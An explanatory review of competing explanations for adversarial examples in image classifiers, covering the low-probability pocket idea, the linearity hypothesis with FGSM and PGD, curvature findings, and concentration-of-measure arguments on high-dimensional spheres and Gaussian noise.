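# Why adversarial examples exist: the competing explanations and how they are taught

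## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, though a person would still give it the original label. In the usual illustration, Google's image classifier GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a panda correctly but classified an altered copy, which looks the same to the eye, as a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the copy by moving each number in the image up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an eight-bit image file can record.

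People attacked classifiers long before deep learning. Spammers added characters to their messages to slip past filters, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017). *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples", found that the best image classifiers of the day failed under changes that people could hardly see. Researchers have disagreed about the cause ever since.

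### Terms and measurements

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate of the input, which for an image is one colour value of one pixel. The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, the most common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, so each colour value may change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

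Most attacks work with the loss, a number that training tries to lower and that is high when the model gives the correct label little probability. Training adjusts the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input so that the loss goes up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

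Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. The sign of the gradient at each coordinate gives the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitude, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

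Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Evaluators cannot try every change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may cause more errors.

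Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, for which they use PGD, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another model trained separately.

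### Five facts to explain

Tiny changes can make a classifier mislabel almost any image. Szegedy and colleagues reported finding, for every network they studied and every image they tried, a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original. They altered a random selection of pictures so that AlexNet, a landmark classifier from 2012, labelled them ostriches. The average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1. One ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Salvatore and colleagues examined more recently has a standard accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255.

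Random noise of the same size rarely causes errors. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Networks A and B had different architectures and were trained on the same half of the training images. Network C had A's architecture but was trained on the other half. The team made minimal changes that fooled A on every test image, tested all three networks on the altered images, and repeated the test with random noise. Sizes in the table are root-mean-square changes per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1.

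| Change to the test images | Size | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made against A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Made against A, then enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

Training on noise does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random noise of plus or minus ε added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

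Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, point out that almost every classifier, even a theoretically optimal one, does worse against chosen changes than against random ones. They analyse an idealised task with d random points in d dimensions, where each point is its own class. A classifier that picks the nearest point withstands any change up to roughly √(2d)/2 in the L2 norm, which grows with d, but a simplified two-layer network that exactly fits all the points can be fooled by a change whose size stays constant as d grows. If this carries over to real networks, the main thing to explain is why they are fooled by changes much smaller than the task would allow a classifier to withstand, rather than why chosen changes do more harm than random ones.

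Linear models are vulnerable too. A linear classifier has no hidden layers and scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fooled one on MNIST with changes of average size 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. The linear classifier was less accurate to begin with (7.4% test error against about 1.6%), but its adversarial examples were about as close to the original images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed each pixel to change by 0.25, a quarter of the range from blank to ink, arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either blank or ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Still, the 2013 comparison is better evidence that tiny changes are enough.

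Adversarial examples transfer between models. In the table, B misclassifies 26.2% of the images made against A. C, which shares no training images with A, misclassifies 5.9%, only slightly more than it does under noise. Enlarging the same changes to 0.1 raises these figures to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still has almost no effect. Transfer is therefore partial and depends heavily on how far the attacker enlarges the changes beyond the minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues add that when separate models err on the same adversarial example, they often give it the same wrong label.

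Adversarial training helps only partly. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut one MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the gain can vanish against stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD worked better. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 87.3% and an accuracy of 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, while the same architecture reached a standard accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training. Robustness has since improved but remains incomplete. The most robust CIFAR-10 model whose samples Salvatore and colleagues display has a robust accuracy of 71.07%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the robust models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 26% to 64% robust accuracy at the smaller budget of 4/255.

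Gorton and Lewis (2025) give a longer list in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They also want an explanation to cover why the perturbations look like noise, why adversarially trained networks are more interpretable, and why, oddly, a network can learn to classify ordinary images from mislabelled adversarial ones.

### The first explanation: low-probability pockets

A network with 2% test error classifies nearly every test image correctly, yet nearly every test image has a misclassified neighbour. To explain how both can be true, Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one even though there is one close to virtually every input. Similarly, there is a rational number close to every real number, but a number drawn at random is almost never rational.

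Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier. Its task is to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. Its error rate on randomly drawn numbers is zero, but there are numbers it gets wrong arbitrarily close to every number it gets right. High accuracy is therefore compatible with universal vulnerability, so that part of the 2013 suggestion holds. The example doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. The only mechanism Szegedy and colleagues hinted at was the strong nonlinearity of deep networks, whose many layers can in principle make the output change sharply between nearby points.

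Pockets fit the first two facts, that tiny changes are enough and that noise is harmless, but they don't explain why linear models are vulnerable or why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A linear classifier divides the input space along flat boundaries, which leave no room for pockets, yet changes of about the same size fool both it and a deep network. If pockets came from the quirks of one network's training, another network should have them in other places, particularly if it learned from different images. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014, but the numbers behind both objections were already in the tables of the 2013 paper, and Szegedy and colleagues had concluded that overfitting to one model or one training set could not fully explain adversarial examples.

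Goodfellow and colleagues also looked for the pockets directly by moving a single MNIST image along the FGSM direction, varying ε. The wrong answers filled a wide, unbroken stretch of the line. This is expected, because a network's scores vary continuously with its input. Any point that the network misclassifies with a clear margin is surrounded by a small ball of points that it also misclassifies, whereas no interval contains only rational numbers. The analogy therefore fails if taken literally. A looser version, in which the pockets have a very small but nonzero volume, survives the continuity argument but still does not explain adversarial examples in linear models or transfer.

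The partial success of adversarial training is weaker evidence. If the pockets were countless and unrelated, correcting the ones an attack finds should leave the rest in place, so the fall from 89.4% to 17.9% suggests that they are related. But that network faced the same attack in testing as in training.

### Existence, ease of search and transfer

People debating adversarial examples often conflate three questions: why such inputs exist, why they are easy to find, and why they transfer between models. An answer to one may not answer the others.

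An adversarial example exists for a given classifier and input if the classifier misclassifies some point within the budget around that input. Proving that such a point exists does not show an attacker how to find it, and the search could be hard because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks around any given image. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, but at nearly the same loss, so an attacker can start from almost anywhere and do about as well. They allow that they may have missed some isolated, much higher peak. A proof that adversarial examples exist does not explain why the peaks PGD finds are so similar in height.

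Explaining transfer requires a claim about what separately trained models have in common, whether that is the data, the architecture or the training method. Results from Mądry and colleagues show that a network can have many adversarial examples of its own and still be fooled by few of those made for another network. A seven-step PGD attack on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Examples made in the same way against a separately trained copy cut it to 64.2%, and examples made against a copy trained only on unmodified images lowered it just to 86.0%.

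Shamir and colleagues (2021) observed in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that the proposed causes already ranged from networks being too nonlinear to networks being too linear. The main candidates now are linearity, high-dimensional geometry, the position of the decision boundary, non-robust but predictive features, and superposition, and university courses do not agree on which to teach. Gorton and Lewis in 2025 and Salvatore and colleagues in March 2026 both state that the field has reached no consensus. Both groups have new theories to offer, which gives them some reason to call the question open, but other researchers' work from the same period also suggests that it is open. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that earlier accounts lack a mechanism inside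 the network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not depend on non-robust features, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026) again emphasizes the number of input dimensions.

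## The linearity hypothesis

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite of the pocket explanation. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, and that a linear model with enough inputs is vulnerable as a matter of arithmetic. The arithmetic is sound, but most of the later dispute is about whether it applies to deep networks.

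### The arithmetic of a linear score

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score w·x + b, where x is the list of inputs, w holds one weight per input and b is a constant. The sign of the score decides the class. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation η that changes no input by more than ε. The score changes by w·η, the sum of every weight multiplied by the change to its input. The attacker makes this sum as large as possible by moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that all the terms are positive:

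$$w\cdot\big(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

The sum of the absolute weights is the L1 norm of w. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the shift is εmn. The budget limits each input separately and doesn't tighten as inputs are added, so the shift grows in proportion to n if m stays the same. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign. The attack succeeds when ε‖w‖₁ is larger than the original score's distance from zero.

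A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If every weight has size 0.01, the L1 norm of the weights is 30.72, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by about 0.96. If the signs of the perturbation are random instead, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen perturbation therefore shifts the score √3,072, or about 55, times as much as the random one. This explains why noise of the same size rarely causes errors and why training on noise helps so little, since random noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum and seldom gives the model a harder input.

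A shift of 0.96 matters only if scores are typically about that close to zero, so the size of the weights alone doesn't determine whether the attack works. Doubling all the weights and b doubles both the shift and the score, and every classification stays the same. The weights also tend to be smaller in models with more inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that standard methods for setting a network's initial weights give them a typical size proportional to 1/√n, so the attacker's shift grows with √n, not with n. For 3,072 inputs, 1/√n is about 0.018, so the weights in the example are a realistic size for a single layer.

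### The step to deep networks

This argument applies to a deep network only if the network is close to linear over the distance the attacker moves the input. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that deep networks are this linear, partly because engineers build them that way. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Both behave linearly over wide ranges, which makes networks easier to train. Engineers tune older sigmoid networks to stay on the nearly straight part of the sigmoid curve for the same reason.

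FGSM came out of this conjecture. It replaces the loss with its straight-line approximation around the input and takes the step that would be best if the approximation held. For a two-class linear model that step really is the most damaging one within the budget. For a deep network it is a gamble, and it paid off:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
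| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The last row is a deliberately nonlinear model, which is confident only about inputs near a learned centre for each class. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks resistant because their confidence drops sharply when they are wrong, but an error rate of 55.4% is high for a model described that way. They also tried deeper models with quadratic units, and every one that resisted the attack had high training error. From this they suggested that models are easy to fool for the same reason they are easy to train.

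The high error rates show that one FGSM step is often enough to cross the decision boundary. They are weaker evidence that the network is linear along that step, because a single step can also cross the boundary of a curved function. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" provides more direct evidence in its test for pockets of adversarial examples, which moves an MNIST image along the FGSM direction and plots a maxout network's ten logits (the class scores it converts into probabilities). The plot shows long straight segments. However, a maxout network is piecewise linear along any line by construction, so only the length of the segments is informative, and the plot covers a single image.

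The hypothesis also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the loss is roughly linear, any large enough perturbation with a positive dot product with its gradient will raise the loss. An adversarial example made for one model will therefore fool another if their gradients point in broadly similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they do, because networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Consistent with this, an ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds had an error rate of 87.9% on adversarial examples made against one of the networks, and 91.1% on examples made against the whole ensemble.

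They tested the conjecture by running two other models on adversarial examples made against a maxout network. Among the examples that both models got wrong, the linear softmax model chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network 54.3% of the time. The hypothesis predicts a gap in this direction. But the radial basis function network was chosen for its nonlinearity and still agreed in more than half the cases, which suggests that something besides linearity, perhaps the shared training data, also makes models err alike. They concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but does not explain all of it.

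### Resolution and the number of inputs

Tanay and Griffin disputed the first step of the argument. The attacker's shift grows with the number of inputs, but so does w·x itself, which the attacker has to overcome. If both grow at the same rate, adding inputs doesn't make the attack any easier.

To illustrate this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little random noise at both sizes, and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, the attacker needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with 51 times as many inputs.

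High dimension alone does not make a linear model vulnerable. Copying every pixel k times and dividing each weight by k leaves every image's score and the L1 norm of the weights unchanged, so the same ε produces the same shift. If the added inputs varied independently, dimension would matter, because the attacker's shift would grow with n while the ordinary variation in w·x grew only with √n. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so raising the resolution is closer to copying.

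Deep networks, though, don't seem to divide their weights in this way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unmodified images did not depend on image size, but the L1 norm of the loss gradient grew roughly with √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Training against PGD weakened this dependence on size and, when it was strong enough, removed it. So an equally robust classifier exists for the larger images, but ordinary training fails to find it. This points to the network's initial and learned weights, rather than the number of inputs, as the cause. The attacks were only 0.08% of the pixel range, so the experiment measures sensitivity very close to the original image.

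Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. To reach its boundary, an attacker must turn the right half grey by changing 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each. A person would also see such an image as halfway between the classes. This classifier has more than three times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 network, so linearity and high input dimension together are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. The score must also be small in magnitude compared with ε‖w‖₁.

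They also object that the linear model's adversarial examples on MNIST are a different phenomenon from those of deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear model on 3s and 7s are plainly visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the one that fools GoogLeNet on the panda looks like fine-grained noise. But this comparison changes both the model and the dataset. When Szegedy and colleagues compared linear and deep models on MNIST alone, fooling either took changes of about the same size, so the difference in visibility may come more from the images than from the network's depth. The difference in pattern is harder to dismiss, and is one reason Tanay and Griffin looked for the cause in the position of the decision boundary relative to the data.

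### Adversarial training makes the loss more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training makes networks more linear. If networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, it should make them less linear. The researchers took a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer convolutional network) trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. They then measured the curvature of the loss around 100 test images, using the eigenvalues of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The extra training strongly reduced the curvature.

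The same change shows up in how well different attacks work. The table gives the accuracy of the two networks at a budget of 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On a linear function, the first step already points in the best direction and later steps can add little. That is nearly true of the fine-tuned network. On the normally trained one, 20 steps cut accuracy from 38.0% to 0.2%, so the gradient must change direction considerably within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues make the same argument against the linearity hypothesis. ImageNet figures in the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also count against it. FGSM produced an error rate of about 63–69% for budgets between 2 and 32 on a 0–255 scale. If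 the scores were linear, a budget 16 times as large would shift them 16 times as far, and the error rate should climb towards 100%.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the departure from linearity directly. Their measure is the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\,\big|$$

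Here ℓ is the loss as a function of the input, δ is the perturbation, and γ is zero when the loss is exactly linear within the budget. They adversarially trained a large CIFAR-10 network with between 1 and 16 PGD steps per training example. With one or two steps, γ was around 10. With four or more, it fell to around 0.1. The networks trained on weak attacks had learned a highly nonlinear loss surface, on which a few gradient steps fail to find the adversarial examples that still exist nearby. This is a likely reason that the networks Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to PGD.

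Both teams then penalised nonlinearity during training to test whether this would make networks more robust. The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues penalised γ together with the slope of the loss. Under their strongest attack, their network was 51.13% accurate, compared with 48.79% for the same architecture after adversarial training. Researchers still use such penalties. *SORA* (2026) describes one from 2024, ELLE, which picks a random point on the line between two perturbed copies of an image and penalises the gap between the loss there and the value expected if the loss changed linearly between the copies. It guards against the sudden loss of robustness that can occur when networks train on attacks that need little compute.

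### Slope and curvature

The two bodies of work use the word "linear" for different properties. An inequality from Qin and colleagues separates them:

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\;\le\;|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

The first term on the right is the change predicted from the slope. Its largest value within the budget is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, the same expression as for a linear classifier with the gradient in place of the weights. The second term is the rest of the change. The 2014 argument requires a steep slope, while the later findings concern the second term, which is small in robust networks. A straight loss is robust only if it is also nearly flat.

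Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked out how the two properties combine when a quadratic function approximates the loss well. Let g be the steepness of the loss at x, ν its greatest curvature, and c the rise in loss that causes a misclassification. If the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest perturbation in the L2 norm has length

$$\|r^*\|=\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

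With g and c both equal to 1 and almost no curvature, the length is 1. Doubling the steepness halves the length to 0.5, and so does keeping the steepness at 1 and raising the curvature to 4. An attacker can therefore benefit from either steepness or curvature, and evidence that one of them matters is not evidence against the other.

It also matters whether "linear" describes the class scores or the loss. The plot from 2014 shows scores, while the later measurements concern the loss, which is curved even when the scores are perfectly linear. Suppose a two-class linear model gives an image a score of 2 for the correct class, and an attacker lowers that score by 4, to −2. The model now misclassifies the image. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), rises from 0.13 to 2.13, while the slope at the original image predicts a rise to only 0.60.

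A loss that is both low and locally linear has to be nearly flat. The usual classification loss cannot go below zero. If it were close to zero at an image and rose steeply in one direction, a straight line would take it below zero in the opposite direction. The predicted rise δ·∇ℓ(x) therefore cannot exceed ℓ(x) + γ. This is why penalising nonlinearity of the loss can produce robustness, but such experiments do not isolate the effect of curvature, because a penalty that straightens the loss around a correctly classified image also flattens it.

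Adversarial training can make a purely linear model less steep, but not less linear. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the effect for logistic regression. The worst-case perturbation subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the score of the correct class, so training against it favors weights with a small L1 norm relative to the scores.

Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues support the 2014 argument about slope. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture with several methods, including gradient penalties, FGSM-style training and PGD training, each at several strengths. The average size of a network's loss gradient predicted its vulnerability to PGD almost perfectly, regardless of training method, and they concluded that vulnerability depends largely on slope. Their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255, while the FGSM and PGD comparison above used 4/255.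 This difference in attack size probably explains most of the difference between the two conclusions, because the contribution of slope grows with ε and that of curvature with ε², so slope should dominate in very small attacks and curvature should matter more in larger ones.

Even with this distinction, part of the original proposal fails. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples result from models being too linear rather than too nonlinear, and they hoped that better optimisation methods would make it possible to train more nonlinear models that resist attack. But PGD is more effective than FGSM against normally trained networks, which shows that the networks' nonlinearity makes them more vulnerable. The crumpled networks that Qin and colleagues studied are even more nonlinear and resist only weak attacks.

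### Attempts to isolate linearity

Few experiments have tried to vary linearity while holding everything else fixed. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They then attacked the networks with FGSM. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger, so the team could not conclude that linearity causes the loss of accuracy. The confidence curves separated clearly, so they linked linearity to the networks' high confidence in wrong answers. But weight decay shrinks the weights without making the network any less linear, so the experiment is better described as a test of slope than of linearity.

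In a further experiment, the team replaced the network's final layer with two designs that have no linear weights and do not force the class probabilities to add up to one. Under strong attacks, both designs kept a clearly higher accuracy than the ordinary final layer, and their confidence fell. Because both designs changed two things at once, the result cannot be attributed to linearity alone. A more serious weakness is the use of FGSM, a one-step attack that overstates the robustness of any model whose curvature sends the step in the wrong direction. The team chose it because a strong attack might have removed the differences between the models.

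Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) studies "unlearnable" data, images altered so that a model trained on them learns little of use, and argues that such data work by making networks more linear. It measures linearity by the drop in accuracy under FGSM. This measure assumes the 2014 hypothesis and so cannot test it. The ResNet-18 results above also suggest that the measure can indicate less linearity when linearity has increased, since fine-tuning made that network more linear but raised its accuracy under FGSM from 38.0% to 61.0%.

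In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether a steady gradient direction goes with robustness. He adversarially trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, once with a budget of 0.1 and once with 0.2. He then attacked both networks with PGD at 0.1 and measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if the direction does not change. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network was far more robust to attacks of size 0.2, with an accuracy of 68.24% against 8.35%. At 0.1, where he measured the gradients, the two had similar accuracies of 75.26% and 72.98%. This suggests that a network can be as robust as another while its gradient is much less steady. The reason may be, as Durgule also suggests, that the loss around its images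 is so flat that the gradient has no strong direction at first. The evidence is modest because it comes from one small architecture and one simple dataset, but it fits the view that how flat the loss is matters more than how straight it is.

### Why training produces steep models

Linearity alone makes a model vulnerable if its scores lie within ε‖w‖₁ of zero. A steep slope also explains why a single gradient step often fools deep networks, though more steps work better. Neither point explains why training produces a model whose scores change steeply in directions that mean nothing to a person.

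Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace part of the answer to the standard initial weights, which keep signals at a constant strength from layer to layer. They prove that for many common architectures this makes the L1 norm of the gradient grow with √n even before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted through ordinary training. Much smaller initial weights would not fix the problem, because the signal would die out in a deep network and training would fail. They also found that gradients stayed much larger around test images than around training images, and that the gap widened during training. Training may therefore flatten the network around the training data but leave it roughly as steep elsewhere as it was at the start.

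The linearity hypothesis explains the size of the gradient better than its direction. The support vector machine trained on half-black and half-white images put its weight on the half a person would look at, but GoogLeNet's gradient on the panda looks like noise. The hypothesis gives no way to predict which kind of weights a given dataset and training method will produce.

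## Arguments from concentration of measure in high dimensions

The linearity hypothesis attributes adversarial examples to the network. In 2018 several groups looked for the cause in the space of inputs instead. They argued that when inputs have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, almost every input lies close to an error, even if errors are very rare and whatever kind of classifier is used. Their theorems assume that the data are spread out in a certain way, and some versions also assume that the classifier errs at a certain rate. Under these assumptions, most inputs lie within a certain distance of an error, or at least of an input that the classifier labels differently. Few people dispute the mathematics, but it is still unclear whether photographs are spread out in the required way.

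### How a small region can be close to everything

On a sphere of radius 1 centred on the origin, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so in 500 dimensions a typical coordinate has a size of only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Whichever direction you call north, nearly every point has a height close to zero and so lies near the equator. The northern hemisphere and the points within 0.1 of it make up 55% of the surface in three dimensions and almost 99% in 500.

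This is an example of concentration of measure. The concentration function α(ε) gives the largest share of probability that can lie farther than ε from a set holding at least half of the probability:

$$\alpha(\varepsilon)=\sup\{\,1-\mu(A_\varepsilon)\;:\;\mu(A)\ge \tfrac12\,\}$$

Here μ is probability, A is any set of inputs and A_ε is everything within ε of A. A distribution is concentrated if α falls quickly as ε grows. The proofs use isoperimetric inequalities, which identify the sets that grow least when expanded by ε. On the sphere, these sets are round caps. Any other region of the same size grows at least as much, so a lower bound on the growth of a cap applies to every possible error region of that size.

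### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this argument to an artificial task. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. A rule that uses the point's distance from the centre classifies every point correctly.

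"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) trained a network with two hidden layers to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The paper then attacked it with a version of PGD that keeps each point on its own sphere, so that the correct label cannot change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the training was repeated in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

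Their theorem applies to any classifier for this task. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance d from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. The error region that stays farthest from the other points is a cap. A single coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so in 500 dimensions a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 2.33/√500, or 0.10. A typical point has a height near zero and needs to move only about that far. At an error rate of 0.01% the distance is still only 0.17. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

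Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 trained networks of three architectures. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the largest the theorem allows. For the network with no observed errors, the average distance was somewhat below the limit, which would be about 0.23 at an error rate of 1 in 10 million.

The theorem does not explain why the error rate is above zero. An experiment with a simpler network suggests a reason. The network's decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes, and it classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. When trained on a constant supply of new points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a fixed set of one million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, even though most of its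 coefficients were outside the range. The wrong coefficients average out on a random point, but an attacker can move along the axes where they are worst. Even when the network started with a perfect boundary, further training lowered the average loss but introduced errors, because the training objective measures average performance and can improve while rare errors appear. On this task, high dimension makes a nearly perfect classifier vulnerable, but adversarial examples are avoidable.

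### Errors in random noise

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs as one can for points on a sphere. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, got round this by studying noisy copies of a single image. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and counted the share μ of copies that the network misclassified. If the decision boundary near the image is flat, its distance from the image is

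$$d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is normal with standard deviation σ. With 1% errors the boundary is 2.33σ away, whatever the number of dimensions. But the length of the noise is about σ√n. An ImageNet network typically takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 388σ, which is 167 times the distance to the boundary. A small error rate under heavy noise thus implies an error very close to the clean image.

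To test the formula, they found the noise level at which the network misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies and compared it with the distance at which PGD finds an error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, the two were related roughly as a flat boundary predicts. In one case, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the poodle region, and PGD reached it at 0.189. An attack free to target any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so applying the formula to one wrong class can greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error.

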